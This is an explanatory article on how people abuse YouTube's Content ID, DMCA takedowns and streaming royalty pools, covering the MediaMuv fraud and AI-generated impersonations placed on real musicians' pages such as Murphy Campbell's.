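# Generative AI and the abuse of automated copyright claims and streaming royalties

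## How do copyright claims and streaming royalties work when software handles them?

People abuse automated copyright claims and streaming royalties by registering music they do not own, sending false legal notices, uploading imitations under a real artist's name, or paying for fake listening. Most want money that would otherwise go to musicians and video makers, but some want a video taken down. Platforms such as YouTube and Spotify use software to match recordings and count plays because no human staff could keep up. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound on request, has made one ingredient of these schemes, the recording, very cheap to produce. But the schemes are older than the models, and they exploit ordinary features of two systems, one that links a video to the owners of its music and another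 that divides a streaming service's revenue.

### Two rights in one song

A recorded song usually contains two copyrighted works, and different people often own them. The musical work is the composition, including any lyrics. The sound recording is a particular performance captured in a file or on a disc. A band that covers someone else's song makes a new recording of the same composition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Musical Works, Sound Recordings & Copyright* (2020) credits the composition to the songwriter or composer, and the recording to the performer, the producer or both.

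*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), an audit of YouTube's copyright software, describes how authors commonly pass these rights on. Songwriters often assign or license their compositions to a music publisher, such as Sony Music Publishing or Warner Chappell, and collecting societies such as SACEM in France and GEMA in Germany license certain uses on writers' behalf. Artists who release their own music can keep the recording rights, while others assign them to a record label in exchange for financing, promotion and distribution.

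The two rights also expire at different times. A composition generally stays in copyright until 70 years after the composer's death, while a US recording is generally protected for 95 years from first publication. Chopin's nocturnes are therefore out of copyright, but a pianist who records one this year owns the rights to her recording. She can stop others from copying it, but she has no claim on another pianist's version of the nocturne.

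Copyright protects a work as soon as someone fixes it, for instance by recording it in an audio file, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright*. Registration is optional, but it creates a public record, and owners of US works need it before they can sue in federal court. Because a valid copyright may be unregistered, platforms have no complete list they can use to check whether someone who claims a song owns it.

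### One upload through Content ID

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over infringing uploads. The software compares uploads with files that rights holders supply. When it finds a match, it applies the action the rights holder has chosen. By December 2024, YouTube had paid rights holders more than $12 billion through Content ID, and in 2025 the software produced about 2.5 billion claims.

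A record label that wants to earn money from YouTube videos that use one of its songs sends YouTube the recording as a reference file, along with the title, the artist, the countries where it holds the rights, and an instruction for what to do when a video matches. YouTube turns the file into a digital fingerprint, a compact summary of the sound that software can search quickly. A music publisher can add its own entry by pointing to a recording of the song and declaring that it owns the underlying composition.

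A travel vlogger then uploads a video with the song playing in the background. The software first searches for the same recording, a step called Audio ID. If it finds none, it searches for the same tune, a step called Melody ID, which lets a publisher claim a cover version that shares no audio with the original. Arnórsson and colleagues take the order of these searches from a patent by Google employees. They add that it applies to each database entry separately, so one video can draw several claims, such as from Sony Music Entertainment for the recording and Warner Chappell for the composition.

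What follows depends on the instruction the claimant left. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* lists three possible actions:

- Block: nobody can watch the video.
- Monetize: YouTube runs ads on the video for the claimant, who sometimes shares the revenue with the uploader.
- Track: the claimant only sees the viewing statistics.

A claimant can choose different actions for different countries, but any active claim blocks a Short, YouTube's vertical clip format, if it runs between one and three minutes.

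Claimants choose to monetize more than 90% of the time. The legal scholar Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, explains that they do so because a blocked video earns nothing, while a monetized one pays both the claimant and the platform, which appears to keep 40 to 50% of the advertising money. The vlogger can easily miss a monetizing claim. YouTube emails her, but the video stays up, her channel receives no penalty, and her viewers notice nothing.

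The weak point in this system is the ownership data, because the claimant supplies it. A fingerprint match can show that the vlogger's video contains a given recording but not who owns it, so YouTube relies on what the claimant typed in. YouTube does not require a copyright expiry date, so claimants have to update their own entries when a work enters the public domain.

YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* requires claimants to hold exclusive rights to everything in a reference file, in every territory they name. That excludes public-domain works, Creative Commons recordings and anything the claimant has licensed non-exclusively. The policy also excludes karaoke versions, sound-alike recordings and production loops, because they resemble other people's audio too closely to identify one owner. Libraries of "royalty free" music, which thousands of video makers may have licensed legitimately,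 must go through manual review before a claim.

YouTube enforces these rules mostly after delivery. A YouTube team uses automated systems and manual review to look for reference files that may be causing problems, then asks the partner to correct them. If the partner does not answer, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim that came from it. TuneCore's *How does YouTube Content ID and Rights Ownership work?* explains that two users who deliver the same content for the same territory also create an ownership conflict, which someone must resolve before delivery can succeed. This check helps only musicians whose music is already in the database, because a false entry creates no conflict if the real owner has never delivered a file.

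### Disputes, appeals and the money in between

The vlogger can dispute the claim, perhaps because she bought a licence for the song. The claimant then has 30 days to respond. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant can release the claim, reinstate it, send a formal takedown notice, or do nothing, in which case the claim expires.

If the claimant reinstates the claim, the vlogger may be able to appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to respond. Uploaders whose videos a claim has blocked may be able to skip the 30-day stage and appeal immediately. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* recommends this option to people who are confident of their rights and want a quick answer. To reject the appeal rather than release the claim, the claimant must send a takedown notice, which moves the dispute out of YouTube's private procedure and into copyright law.

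A valid notice removes the video and puts a copyright strike on the channel. The claimant can schedule the removal a week ahead, which gives the vlogger time to avoid the strike by canceling her appeal or deleting the video. If the video is removed, she can file a counter-notification, and the claimant then has 10 business days to show that it has started legal action. A claimant that doesn't intend to sue can therefore keep a claim in place for about 51 days, even if the vlogger responds to each step the same day: 30 for the dispute, 7 for the appeal and 14 for the counter-notification. A scheduled removal adds another week.

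The claimant reviews both the dispute and the appeal against its own claim. YouTube says this is because it "can't make ownership determinations", since it does not know who has licensed what to whom. That is partly fair, because a licence is a private contract and two honest parties can often settle the matter by comparing paperwork. The process works much less well when the claimant is dishonest, because the person who profits from the claim also rules on the objection, and the uploader has to risk a strike to get past them. Uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of claims.

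A video can keep earning money during a dispute if both sides want to run ads. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, when an uploader disputes a claim within five days, YouTube holds all the revenue from the first day of the claim and later pays it to whoever wins. After five days, YouTube holds only what the video earns from the date of the dispute. For a video that makes $50 a day, a dispute on the third day keeps all the money from the claimant until the outcome. If the owner disputes only after 20 days, about $1,000 has already gone to the claimant. When a claimant reinstates a claim, the uploader has five days to appeal before the held money goes to the claimant.

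### Takedown notices under the DMCA

A takedown notice does something narrower than a claim, and it carries legal weight. Under section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a company that hosts other people's uploads can avoid paying damages for their infringements if, among other conditions, it removes material promptly when a copyright owner complains. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbor. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists what the complaint must contain:

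- the sender's signature and contact details;
- the copyrighted work and the location of the infringing copy;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that nobody authorized the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is authorized to act for the owner.

The sender needs neither a lawyer nor a copyright registration.

To keep the safe harbor, the host must then remove the material "expeditiously" and tell the uploader. It may refuse, but it then loses the safe harbor for that material and could owe damages if the material infringes. A host loses far less money by removing a lawful video, so the law encourages hosts to remove material.

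An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can file a counter-notification, which must include a name, an address, a telephone number, a sworn statement and consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant reports that it has sued. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* warns that the law requires the company to share the document with the claimant, although a lawyer can file it for the uploader. An uploader who suspects that the claimant is a fraud or a stalker must therefore either pay a lawyer or reveal a home address.

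YouTube calls a takedown notice a copyright removal request. In 2022 it received requests covering more than 16 million videos, and software handles many such requests too. According to YouTube's *About copyright removal requests*, machine-learning systems trained on earlier human decisions handle a request when they are highly confident that it is complete and not abusive, and human reviewers take the uncertain ones.

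A notice can only take down the particular videos it identifies, whereas a reference file keeps generating claims on new uploads for as long as it stays in the database, and those claims can send the videos' advertising money to the claimant. A person who knowingly misrepresents infringement in a notice can owe damages under the DMCA. For bad claims, YouTube can disable a reference file or end a partner's access under its own partner rules.

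### Who may use which tool

YouTube gives its stronger tools to fewer people. The counts below come from YouTube and cover July to December 2023.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it does | Active users | Claims or requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | Anyone with an account | Sends a takedown notice for named videos | 169,424 | 1.5 million |
| Copyright Match Tool | Members of YouTube's revenue-sharing program; people who have sent a valid takedown notice | Finds likely copies for the user to review, then archive, report or raise with the uploader | 98,503 | 2.2 million |
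| Enterprise webform | Frequent senders with a record of valid notices | Sends takedown notices in bulk | 2,064 | 3.4 million |
| Content ID | Approved owners of large catalogues, and firms that act for others | Claims matching uploads automatically, to block, monetize or track | 4,511 | 1,016 million |

Dividing the last column by the one before it shows how much power each tool gives a single user. Over six months, the average webform user asked for about nine removals, while the average active Content ID partner made about 225,000 claims. The Copyright Match Tool uses the same matching technology as Content ID, but a person has to decide what to do about each match, and the tool offers no way to collect the ad revenue.

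YouTube says it restricts access to prevent abuse, because one invalid reference file can strip thousands of videos of their income. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, applicants for direct access must own exclusive rights to "a substantial body of original material" that people frequently upload to YouTube. There were 7,626 partners with access by 2025, and 4,454 of them used it. The partners include the three major record labels, film studios and collecting societies.

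Those figures understate how many people can put a file into the database, because many partners act for others. For independent musicians, the most important of these partners are distributors, which deliver recordings to streaming services and often register them in Content ID as well. When TuneCore, a large distributor, sends a customer's music to YouTube, Content ID automatically creates an entry for it. Other intermediaries include publishing administrators and specialist rights-management firms, and most charge a fee or take a share of the revenue. Using an intermediary may be the only practical way for a musician with a small catalogue to get recordings into Content ID. The US Copyright Office has recorded complaints that YouTube's access policy excludes smaller owners, though Arnórsson and colleagues caution that some of these owners may stay away because they would earn less than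 the service costs.

Indirect access also means that YouTube vets the distributor, and the distributor has to vet its own customers. The distributor may have hundreds of thousands of customers and may know them only through an online form.

### From a play to a payment

The same distributors also deliver music to Spotify, Apple Music and other streaming services. When a distributor delivers a recording, it names the artist and the account to pay, so no one has to find the song in other people's videos. The service then counts plays.

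One play produces more than one payment because the recording and the composition carry separate rights. For the recording, the service pays the label, or the distributor if the artist has no label, which keeps its contractual share or fee and passes the rest to the artist. For the composition, the website PolicyRisk lists two royalties on a US Spotify stream. A performance royalty reaches the songwriter and publisher through a performing rights organization such as ASCAP or BMI, and a mechanical royalty pays for reproducing the song.

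The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) collects that mechanical royalty under the Music Modernization Act of 2018. The act created a blanket licence, which since January 2021 has let qualifying services use compositions without negotiating with each owner. The services pay the MLC, which passes the money on. Songwriters or their publishers must register their songs through the MLC's online portal to be paid, so here too payment depends on information that the payee supplies. The MLC does not administer rights for YouTube. A person who writes and releases their own music can collect royalties for the recording through a distributor, and for the composition through the MLC and a performing rights organization.

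Most large services pay royalties from a pro-rata pool. They set aside a share of their revenue for a period and divide it according to each recording's share of all plays, so the amount per play varies. If the pool is $1 million and there are 200 million real plays, each play earns 0.5 cents. If someone then adds 10 million fake plays of their own tracks, the same $1 million is split across 210 million plays. Each play earns about 0.476 cents, and the fraudster collects about $47,600.

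In general, with a pool of *P*, real plays *R* and fake plays *F*, the fraudster receives *P* × *F* / (*R* + *F*), and everyone else together loses that amount. The service pays out $1 million either way. An honest musician with 2 million plays would have earned $10,000 and now earns about $9,524. She is unlikely to notice the missing $476, and her royalty statement wouldn't show where it went. Actual services have separate pools for different countries and subscription types, and a fraudster who pays for the accounts that generate the fake plays puts a little money back in, but money still moves from everyone else to the fraudster.

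A false Content ID claim takes advertising money from one uploader, who is notified by email and can dispute the claim. Fake streams take a small amount from every rights holder in the royalty pool, and those rights holders get no notice and have no claim to dispute. Streaming services and distributors hold the listening data, so detecting fake streams falls to them.

Music generators can supply recordings for either system. Suno, one of the best known, turns a short written description or a set of lyrics into a finished song with vocals and instruments, typically within a few minutes. In late 2025 it sold a $10 monthly plan that covered up to 500 songs and a $30 plan that covered up to 2,000, or 1.5 to 2 cents a song. At the half-cent rate in the example above, four plays cover the cost of generating a track. Distribution fees and fake listening are now the larger expense. Before such tools,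 someone who wanted ten thousand tracks had to commission them, copy them or make them by hand. At Suno's 2025 prices, generating that many costs $150 to $200.

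## How can someone be paid through Content ID for music they do not own?

The most profitable known method is to register a recording that its real owner has never registered. Content ID then correctly finds the recording in other people's videos but sends the advertising money to the wrong person. Between 2016 and 2021, two men in the United States, Jose Teran and Webster Batista, took about $23.4 million this way, mostly from Latin musicians. They did this before song generators such as Suno were on sale, and they didn't need one because the songs they claimed already had listeners.

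### How MediaMuv took $23 million

In his *Plea Agreement* (2022) with the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, Batista explained how the fraud began. In 2016 he noticed that nobody was collecting money on many recordings he found online. He uploaded some to YouTube, said they were his, and began to receive royalties. Early the next year he and Teran set up a company, MediaMuv, to do the same thing on a large scale.

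On February 13, 2017, Batista emailed YouTube from a Hotmail address and signed someone else's name. He wrote that MediaMuv owned more than 50,000 songs and wanted access to YouTube's content management system, the dashboard that partners use to deliver reference files and manage claims. YouTube gave the company a contract.

In April MediaMuv also signed with a rights administrator, a firm that handles Content ID claims for music owners and passes on the money. The firm, called "A.R." in court papers, is AdRev, according to TorrentFreak's *Lead YouTube Content ID Scammer Requests Reduced Prison Sentence* (2023). TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021) reports that MediaMuv described itself in the AdRev contract as the writer, publisher and copyright holder of its library, and promised to hold back any song it suspected it had no right to monetize.

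The pair apparently claimed this library before they had assembled it. Once they had access, they paid between five and eight people to search YouTube for Latin recordings that nobody was monetizing. Choosing such songs avoided most ownership conflicts. The searchers downloaded the songs, made up record label names for them, and received a share of the royalties. Teran and Batista then uploaded the files as MediaMuv's property.

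YouTube paid the royalties to AdRev, which passed them on to Teran and Batista, usually in transfers of more than $10,000. Batista put the total at $23,464,450. The indictment listed $20.8 million in payments from AdRev over almost four years, and Batista's figure is probably higher because it covers a longer period. His total averages about $470 for each of the 50,000 titles, or less than $100 a year. Many owners could fail to notice a sum that small, but some artists lost far more. According to the indictment, the pair earned $132,702 from the music of one artist, "J.L.P." In *MediaMuv Principals Charged with Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, alleged that the 30 artists whose songs earned the most received nothing.

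### Why nobody stopped it

YouTube and AdRev both had reason to ask for proof of ownership, but there is little sign that either received proof covering the catalogue. The earliest ownership documents Batista mentions date from July 2017, five months after his email. He or Teran forged three contracts with companies that supposedly managed some of the artists, and the pair sent them to YouTube and AdRev to keep the operation going. The timing suggests that someone had started asking questions. Three contracts could hardly account for 50,000 songs, and a call to one of the artists might have exposed the forgery. The pair also sent emails in the names of invented employees.

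AdRev had MediaMuv's written promise that it owned the music. Such a promise lets an administrator sue the client if it is false, but it doesn't prove ownership. Marshall (2022) co-founded Thematic, a company that manages Content ID rights for independent musicians. Her article *About the recent YouTube Content ID Abuse Issues* argues that all such intermediaries depend on what their clients tell them, and that a firm with tens of thousands of clients will inevitably handle some false declarations.

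Intermediaries also have a financial reason not to check ownership too closely, since many of them keep a share of what they collect. *$500 Million Copyright Clash*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a lawsuit in which major record labels alleged that the distributor TuneCore and its parent company, Believe, benefited from royalties on infringing uploads that the two companies could have stopped. That case concerns distribution more broadly, and nothing in the MediaMuv prosecution suggests that AdRev knew about the fraud. Batista's lawyer listed AdRev among those the pair had deceived.

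YouTube relied on companies that already had access to Content ID. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports that MediaMuv had no direct access and worked only through AdRev. But Batista, in an account he agreed to swear to, says MediaMuv had its own contract with YouTube and uploaded songs through its own access. If he is right, MediaMuv got past YouTube's vetting as well as AdRev's. Having both contracts may even have helped, because each company could be reassured by the other's willingness to deal with MediaMuv.

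YouTube's *Content Manager responsibilities and feature access* now requires partners to keep invalid reference files below 1% of their catalogue and to have no more than 500 of them in 30 days. YouTube may slow or stop deliveries from a partner that exceeds either limit. These limits put pressure on careless distributors but would do less to stop another fraud like MediaMuv, because someone first has to discover that a file is invalid, and the musicians best placed to do so don't know that the file exists.

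Those musicians get no warning, because YouTube's email goes to the uploader, who may be a fan with no connection to the artist. Some musicians learned about MediaMuv only when they uploaded their own songs and received a claim. Marshall says artists cannot look up who is managing their music in Content ID, and she proposes a searchable database. She checked 150 of Thematic's leading recordings and found more than 25 with the wrong owner listed for the composition, all without the artists' knowledge. She blames badly merged records and does not say how many of the errors, if any, were deliberate.

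### Complaints, charges and sentences

Video makers noticed MediaMuv long before prosecutors charged anyone. TorrentFreak found complaints about the company on Google's support forums from 2017, including one with more than 150 replies. By 2018 a Twitter account was devoted to the subject. Complaining to MediaMuv did not help. The *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023) quotes an email from Teran to a person who had accused the company of taking his royalties. Teran replied that it had contracts and "we can keep discussing this in front of a federal judge, thanks." A musician owed a hundred dollars was unlikely to take the dispute to court.

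Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, built the case. Neither the plea agreement nor the sentencing memorandum explains what first led them to the pair. When law enforcement interviewed Teran in October 2019, he admitted using a MediaMuv email address that belonged to a "jmedina". Royalty payments continued for another two years.

A grand jury indicted both men on 30 counts on November 16, 2021. Two weeks later, another $285,344 in YouTube royalties arrived in an account Teran controlled. He opened an account at a different bank the same day and moved $191,450 into it. YouTube withheld further payments after he appeared in court.

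Both men pleaded guilty. Teran, who had personally received about $6.3 million, got 70 months in prison in June 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023). Batista got 46 months that summer, although he had started the scheme. TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* found no explanation in the court papers for the difference. The same article reports that more than 75,000 songs were wrongly claimed, 50% more than the figure in the pleas.

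The court ordered the two men to repay $3,365,353, about 14% of what they had taken. The amount is low partly because it depended on victims coming forward, and roughly 800 artists did. Most of the victims lived outside the United States, and prosecutors were still expanding their Spanish-language notices when Teran was sentenced. The Recording Industry Association of America, the US record labels' trade body, submitted $1.25 million of the claims on behalf of hundreds of artists. Musicians without a label or a lawyer had to learn that an Arizona court was awarding restitution before they could claim it.

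### Beats and loops that many people share

A musician can also claim other people's videos by mistake after misunderstanding a licence. Many rappers record over a beat, a finished instrumental track that a producer may license to any number of artists. Other musicians build songs from loops, short passages of recorded sound that come with music software. A rapper who releases a song over a licensed beat owns his vocals but not the instrumental. If his distributor registers the whole song in Content ID, the software can match the instrumental in every other song that uses it.

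In December 2018, the British rapper Dan Bull received a claim on a video of his own song from another independent rapper, whose voice did not appear in it. Both had used the same non-exclusive instrumental, as Techdirt recounts in *YouTube's $100 Million Upload Filter Failures Demonstrate What A Disaster Article 13*. When Bull disputed the claim, YouTube told him that "the copyright owner", meaning the other rapper, was reviewing it. Nothing in the account suggests that the other rapper meant to cheat. He had registered his own song, and Content ID matched the instrumental in Bull's video.

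A person could do the same thing on purpose by registering a popular loop to collect from everyone who uses it, and an outsider could not tell the deliberate claims from the accidental ones. Even the claimant may not know where the sound came from. The guitarist Paul Davids received a claim over a backing track he had made himself years earlier. According to TorrentFreak's *‘YouTube’s Copyright Mess Is Stifling Music Education’*, someone had apparently copied it and passed it off to another person as an original recording. The person who ended up with the recording may therefore have acted honestly.

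Distributors try to keep shared sounds out of Content ID. TuneCore refuses a track with a beat that has appeared in earlier songs, even if the customer now holds an exclusive licence. Ditto Music's *Is my music eligible for YouTube Content ID* sets out a similar rule. These rules exist because an exclusive licence doesn't cancel the licences the producer sold before it. The earlier songs are still lawful, and a new reference file would match them.

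These rules are hard to enforce on a customer who doesn't mention the other licences. YouTube can spot the problem if two people register songs with the same beat. According to Revelator's *YouTube Content ID*, both parties then get a notice and can review the overlapping section.

Some ownership disputes depend on a private agreement, so a distributor cannot settle them by listening to the track. In a 2025 lawsuit, Chosen Few Emerald Entertainment accused Black Diamond Music, Nota Loca Music and others of wrongly claiming two recordings, "Siente El Boom" and its remix, and collecting royalties through YouTube and other services. Law Journal Newsletters' *Fresh Filings* (2025) reports that Chosen Few says it owns both recordings and made a $5,000 work-for-hire payment, meaning a fee for work that belongs to whoever commissioned it. If Chosen Few's allegations are correct, the platforms paid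 the wrong company, but an honest disagreement about the contract would have produced the same database entries.

### Recordings that collect from unrelated videos

The distributor Sepulchral Silence describes another scheme, in which customers send Content ID recordings they may actually own, then collect money from large numbers of spam videos or pirated films and television shows. The music presumably plays somewhere in those videos, though the distributor does not explain how it gets there. YouTube bars partners from using their access to earn money on ineligible videos. A claim based on background music can get around that restriction, and the advertising money goes to the music's owner instead of the film's.

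Sepulchral Silence's warning signs mostly concern the account rather than the music:

- an automatically generated email address and an empty or false profile;
- artists with generic names and no presence anywhere else online;
- several customers who share one payment account;
- delivery to only one or two services, with nearly all the royalties coming from one of them;
- simple instrumentals, often solo piano, that the customer appears to have mass-produced with AI or with MIDI, a format that tells software instruments which notes to play.

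None of these signs proves much alone, and a shy pianist with a plain album cover could match several. The distributor says the typical offender shows a combination. It also says some customers may have hired an outside promotion service without knowing how it raised their income. The distributor gives no figures for how many accounts it has caught or how many honest ones it has flagged.

The boundary between abuse and aggressive marketing is also disputed. Blast Off, a small music company, encourages video makers to use its roughly 800 tracks in YouTube Shorts and collects the music royalties when they do. Its rights partner, Downtown, ended the relationship over concerns that the tracks were appearing in videos that broke YouTube's rules, and Blast Off sued. According to Complete Music Update's *Downtown accused of planning calculated destruction of a short-lived YouTube music client*,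 Downtown calls the business model "parasitic" and says it acted responsibly by leaving quickly. Blast Off says the concerns were minor, involved only a few videos, and gave Downtown an excuse to get out of its contract. It also says the split displaced a network of more than 20,000 video creators.

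## How are AI imitations used to take real musicians' royalties?

Usually someone generates a song, tells a distributor that an established musician made it, and collects the royalties when that musician's fans play it. The song appears on the musician's Spotify or Apple Music page, next to their real releases. MediaMuv had to search for recordings that already had listeners, whereas an imitation attracts listeners through the musician's name and costs a few cents to generate.

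Some accounts describe a more elaborate scheme, in which a person registers an AI imitation in Content ID and uses it to claim the original musician's videos. They usually cite the case of Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina. Someone put AI covers on her Spotify page, and her videos were claimed, but there is little evidence that the covers were connected to the claims.

### What happened to Murphy Campbell

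Campbell posts her performances of traditional Appalachian songs on YouTube. In January 2026 she found several songs on her Spotify profile that she had never uploaded. She had recorded all of them, but the vocals sounded wrong. She concluded that someone had made AI covers from her YouTube performances and released the covers under her name. O'Brien (2026) ran one of the songs, "Four Marys", through two AI detectors for The Verge article *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, and both rated it as probably AI-generated.

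It took Campbell some time to get the songs removed. "I became a pest," she said. By April they seemed to be gone from Apple Music and YouTube Music, but at least one was still on Spotify, under a second profile also called Murphy Campbell.

On March 25, the day Rolling Stone published an article about the fakes, someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded a series of videos to YouTube through Vydia, a distributor owned by the music company gamma. The videos never became public, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), but the uploader used them to make Content ID claims on several of Campbell's own videos. YouTube told her she was "now sharing revenues with the copyright owners" of the music in her performance of "Darling Corey".

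All the songs involved are in the public domain, including "In the Pines", which dates to at least the 1870s. Nobody owns the compositions, but Campbell owns her recordings of them. If the software matched those recordings, the claimant was taking a share of the income from her own work.

Vydia released the claims and banned the user. Its founder, Roy LaManna, told The Verge that only 0.02% of the more than 6 million claims Vydia had filed were found invalid, which he called "amazing" by industry standards. That is about 1,200 claims, not counting invalid ones that nobody caught. YouTube declined to comment. Spotify was testing a feature that would let artists approve songs before they appear on their profiles, though Campbell doubted it would work as promised.

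Many retellings merge these events into a single scheme. The website Rude Vulture says Vydia distributed the AI covers and then filed claims against the videos used to make them. The Substack newsletter vinylculture gives much the same account. The OECD's *AI-Generated Music Impersonations and Copyright Fraud Target Folk Artist Murphy Campbell* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, says the fakes led to takedowns of Campbell's original work. O'Brien and Music Business Worldwide mention only claims on her revenue, not takedowns.

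LaManna says the two incidents were separate and that Vydia had no connection to the AI covers or to "Timeless Sounds IR", the name Campbell gave for whoever uploaded them. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Vydia should be able to check whether it delivered the covers. It would be much harder for Vydia to rule out that "Murphy Rider" had released them through another distributor under another name.

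The date doesn't settle the matter either, because the person behind the covers may have come back when the article appeared, or a stranger may have read it and realized that Campbell's recordings were not in Content ID. LaManna thinks something like the second is more likely, that people noticed the gap and "exploited the system to file the song first". Neither The Verge nor Music Business Worldwide identifies the person behind either name.

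### Fake releases on real artists' pages

The fake covers on Campbell's profile are a common type of fraud. When a distributor delivers a song, the streaming service relies heavily on what the distributor's customer typed in to decide which artist's page to put it on. Paul Bender, an Australian musician who found four AI songs on the profiles of his band The Sweet Enoughs, described the process in AFP's *'Easiest scam in the world'* (2025): "You just say: 'Yes that's me'".

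*I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music* (Maiberg, 2026) describes how a reporter made a song called "Riding High" with a simple prompt to the music generator Udio. On September 10, 2026, he released it on the official pages of Lathe of Heaven, a Brooklyn punk band, without the band's knowledge. It appeared on Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music. One success doesn't show how often such uploads get through, but the band's verified Spotify page didn't prevent this one. Spotify had introduced its optional approval tool almost six months earlier.

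Inactive and dead artists make good targets because fake songs on their pages are less likely to be noticed. The indie rock band Here We Go Magic had released nothing since 2015 when a song called "Water Spring Mountain" appeared on its pages in October 2025. Its former frontman, Luke Temple, learned about it from Instagram messages. Michigan Public's *Your favorite band has a new single?* (2025) reports that Tidal removed the song and Spotify promised to do the same, while YouTube did not reply. People had also uploaded AI songs to the pages of Uncle Tupelo, a defunct band, and of the country singer Blaze Foley, who died in 1989.

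Working musicians are targets too. In July 2025 a fan congratulated the British folk singer Emily Portman on a new album, *Orca*, that she had not made. She told AFP that the song titles resembled her own and that the music imitated her instrumentation and lyrics. She and Bender asked the platforms to remove the fakes, and the removals took between 24 hours and eight weeks.

Spotify took three weeks to correct Portman's page, according to Simpson, a music journalist writing for MusicRadar. The company said the albums belonged to a different artist with the same name and had gone to the wrong profile. Such mix-ups do happen because artists' names aren't unique, but it would be quite a coincidence if a second Emily Portman released AI music in the first one's style. Spotify's explanation is also compatible with fraud, since a fraudster can sign up under the name of the artist they want to imitate.

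The imitations are often poor. The Here We Go Magic song sounded nothing like the band. KEXP's *AI-Generated Music Is Siphoning Streams from Artists in Seattle and Beyond* (2024) describes an earlier case in which the band Joy Wants Eternity was most embarrassed that some people thought a suspected AI album was a real release. The music doesn't have to be convincing for long, because a fan who plays it out of curiosity has already added to the stream count.

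Each fake earns very little. The British singer Ormella, who has about 83,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, found an AI song on her profile in January 2026, a few days after she released a live EP. Spotify notified her most devoted fans, and the song got about 1,000 plays on its first day. Chow (2026), in *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming—and Musicians Are Fighting Back*, estimates that the uploader earned a few dollars from those plays.

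Ormella found the same recording on another singer's page, with a different title and cover. The scheme probably makes money by putting each recording on many pages. At half a cent per play, a recording played 1,000 times a day on one page would earn $5 a day. With the same number of plays on each of 200 pages, it would earn $1,000 a day until the platforms removed it. Fraudsters can also use bots to add fake plays. Dougie Brown of the trade body UK Music told AFP that bots multiply plays tenfold, though he gave no data for particular cases.

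Most of this money comes from others in the royalty pool rather than from the musician whose name is on the song. If 1,000 of Ormella's fans play the fake instead of one of her songs, she loses about $5. If they play it in addition to her songs, the loss is spread across everyone in the pool, and her share is tiny. Temple said the lost fractions of a cent bothered him less than the theft of his band's identity. A new release also gets fans' attention only once, and in Ormella's case the fake overshadowed a project she had made partly as a protest against generated music.

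Nobody has published a reliable count of impersonation uploads. In March 2026, Sony Music said it had asked streaming services to take down more than 135,000 AI impersonations, according to Chow. That figure covers only Sony's requests, and independent musicians such as Campbell and Portman have no department to make requests for them.

### Songs copied and released under another name

Some people upload AI-altered copies of songs without crediting the artist. In April 2026 a track called "Run Run River" reached number two on the song-recognition app Shazam and drew tens of millions of plays. Someone had taken "Angels Above Me", a 2019 single by the California reggae band Stick Figure, sped it up, changed the lead vocal with AI and added a dance beat. Brown reported in *‘We were just being ripped off’* (2026) that the track didn't credit the band and that the uploaders made thousands of dollars.

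This kind of copying can cost one musician much more than a fake on a profile. Listeners chose a song that Stick Figure wrote and recorded, but the royalties went to someone else. These copies are also harder for the artist to find. A fake on Ormella's page reaches people who know her voice and can warn her, while most people who heard "Run Run River" had no reason to think of Stick Figure.

An AI copy can even come out before the original. In late February 2026 the British songwriter Benedict Cork posted part of an unfinished song, "Something Kinda Strange", on TikTok, where it got more than 100,000 plays. Within days a full version was on streaming services under the name Eduardo Arguelles. Someone had run the clip through an AI generator, which added instruments, backing vocals, a second verse and a bridge. Cork told Chow that he wished he had written some of the new lyrics. He got the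 copy removed after a few days.

The 2025 song "I Run", by the act HAVEN., is harder to classify. Many listeners thought its AI-altered vocal was the British singer Jorja Smith, but HAVEN. released the song under its own name, so the dispute is about the voice and whether HAVEN. took advantage of the resemblance. According to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025), TikTok and the streaming services removed the song in November after industry bodies decided that it broke copyright and impersonation rules. HAVEN. then rerecorded it with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, and that version is available. Smith's label, FAMM, has also made a claim over the song.

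### Could an imitation claim the original recording?

An AI imitation can take money from the original artist through Content ID only if the software matches the two. LaManna wrote on LinkedIn that reference files "require an exact match" and that an AI version of a song therefore won't produce a claim. He compared such a claim to an AI fingerprint implicating someone in a crime.

Content ID can match audio that isn't identical to the original recording. For example, it can recognize a song playing in the background of a travel video, under speech and traffic noise. Its melody search can find a match even when two recordings share no audio.

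How someone made an imitation affects whether a fingerprint can match it to the original recording. Some AI tools separate a recording into voice and instruments, change the voice and put the two back together. The original banjo or guitar is still in the result, and a fingerprint might well match it. "Run Run River" was an altered recording of this general type, although speeding up a track makes a match harder. If a generator produces a new performance from a written description, the result contains none of the original sound, so only the melody search could connect it to the original.

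It is unclear whether Campbell's covers contained any of her original audio. Vinylculture quotes her as saying that the singer sounded like a "bro-country singer" and the music like a "warbled, metallic mess", which suggests heavy processing.

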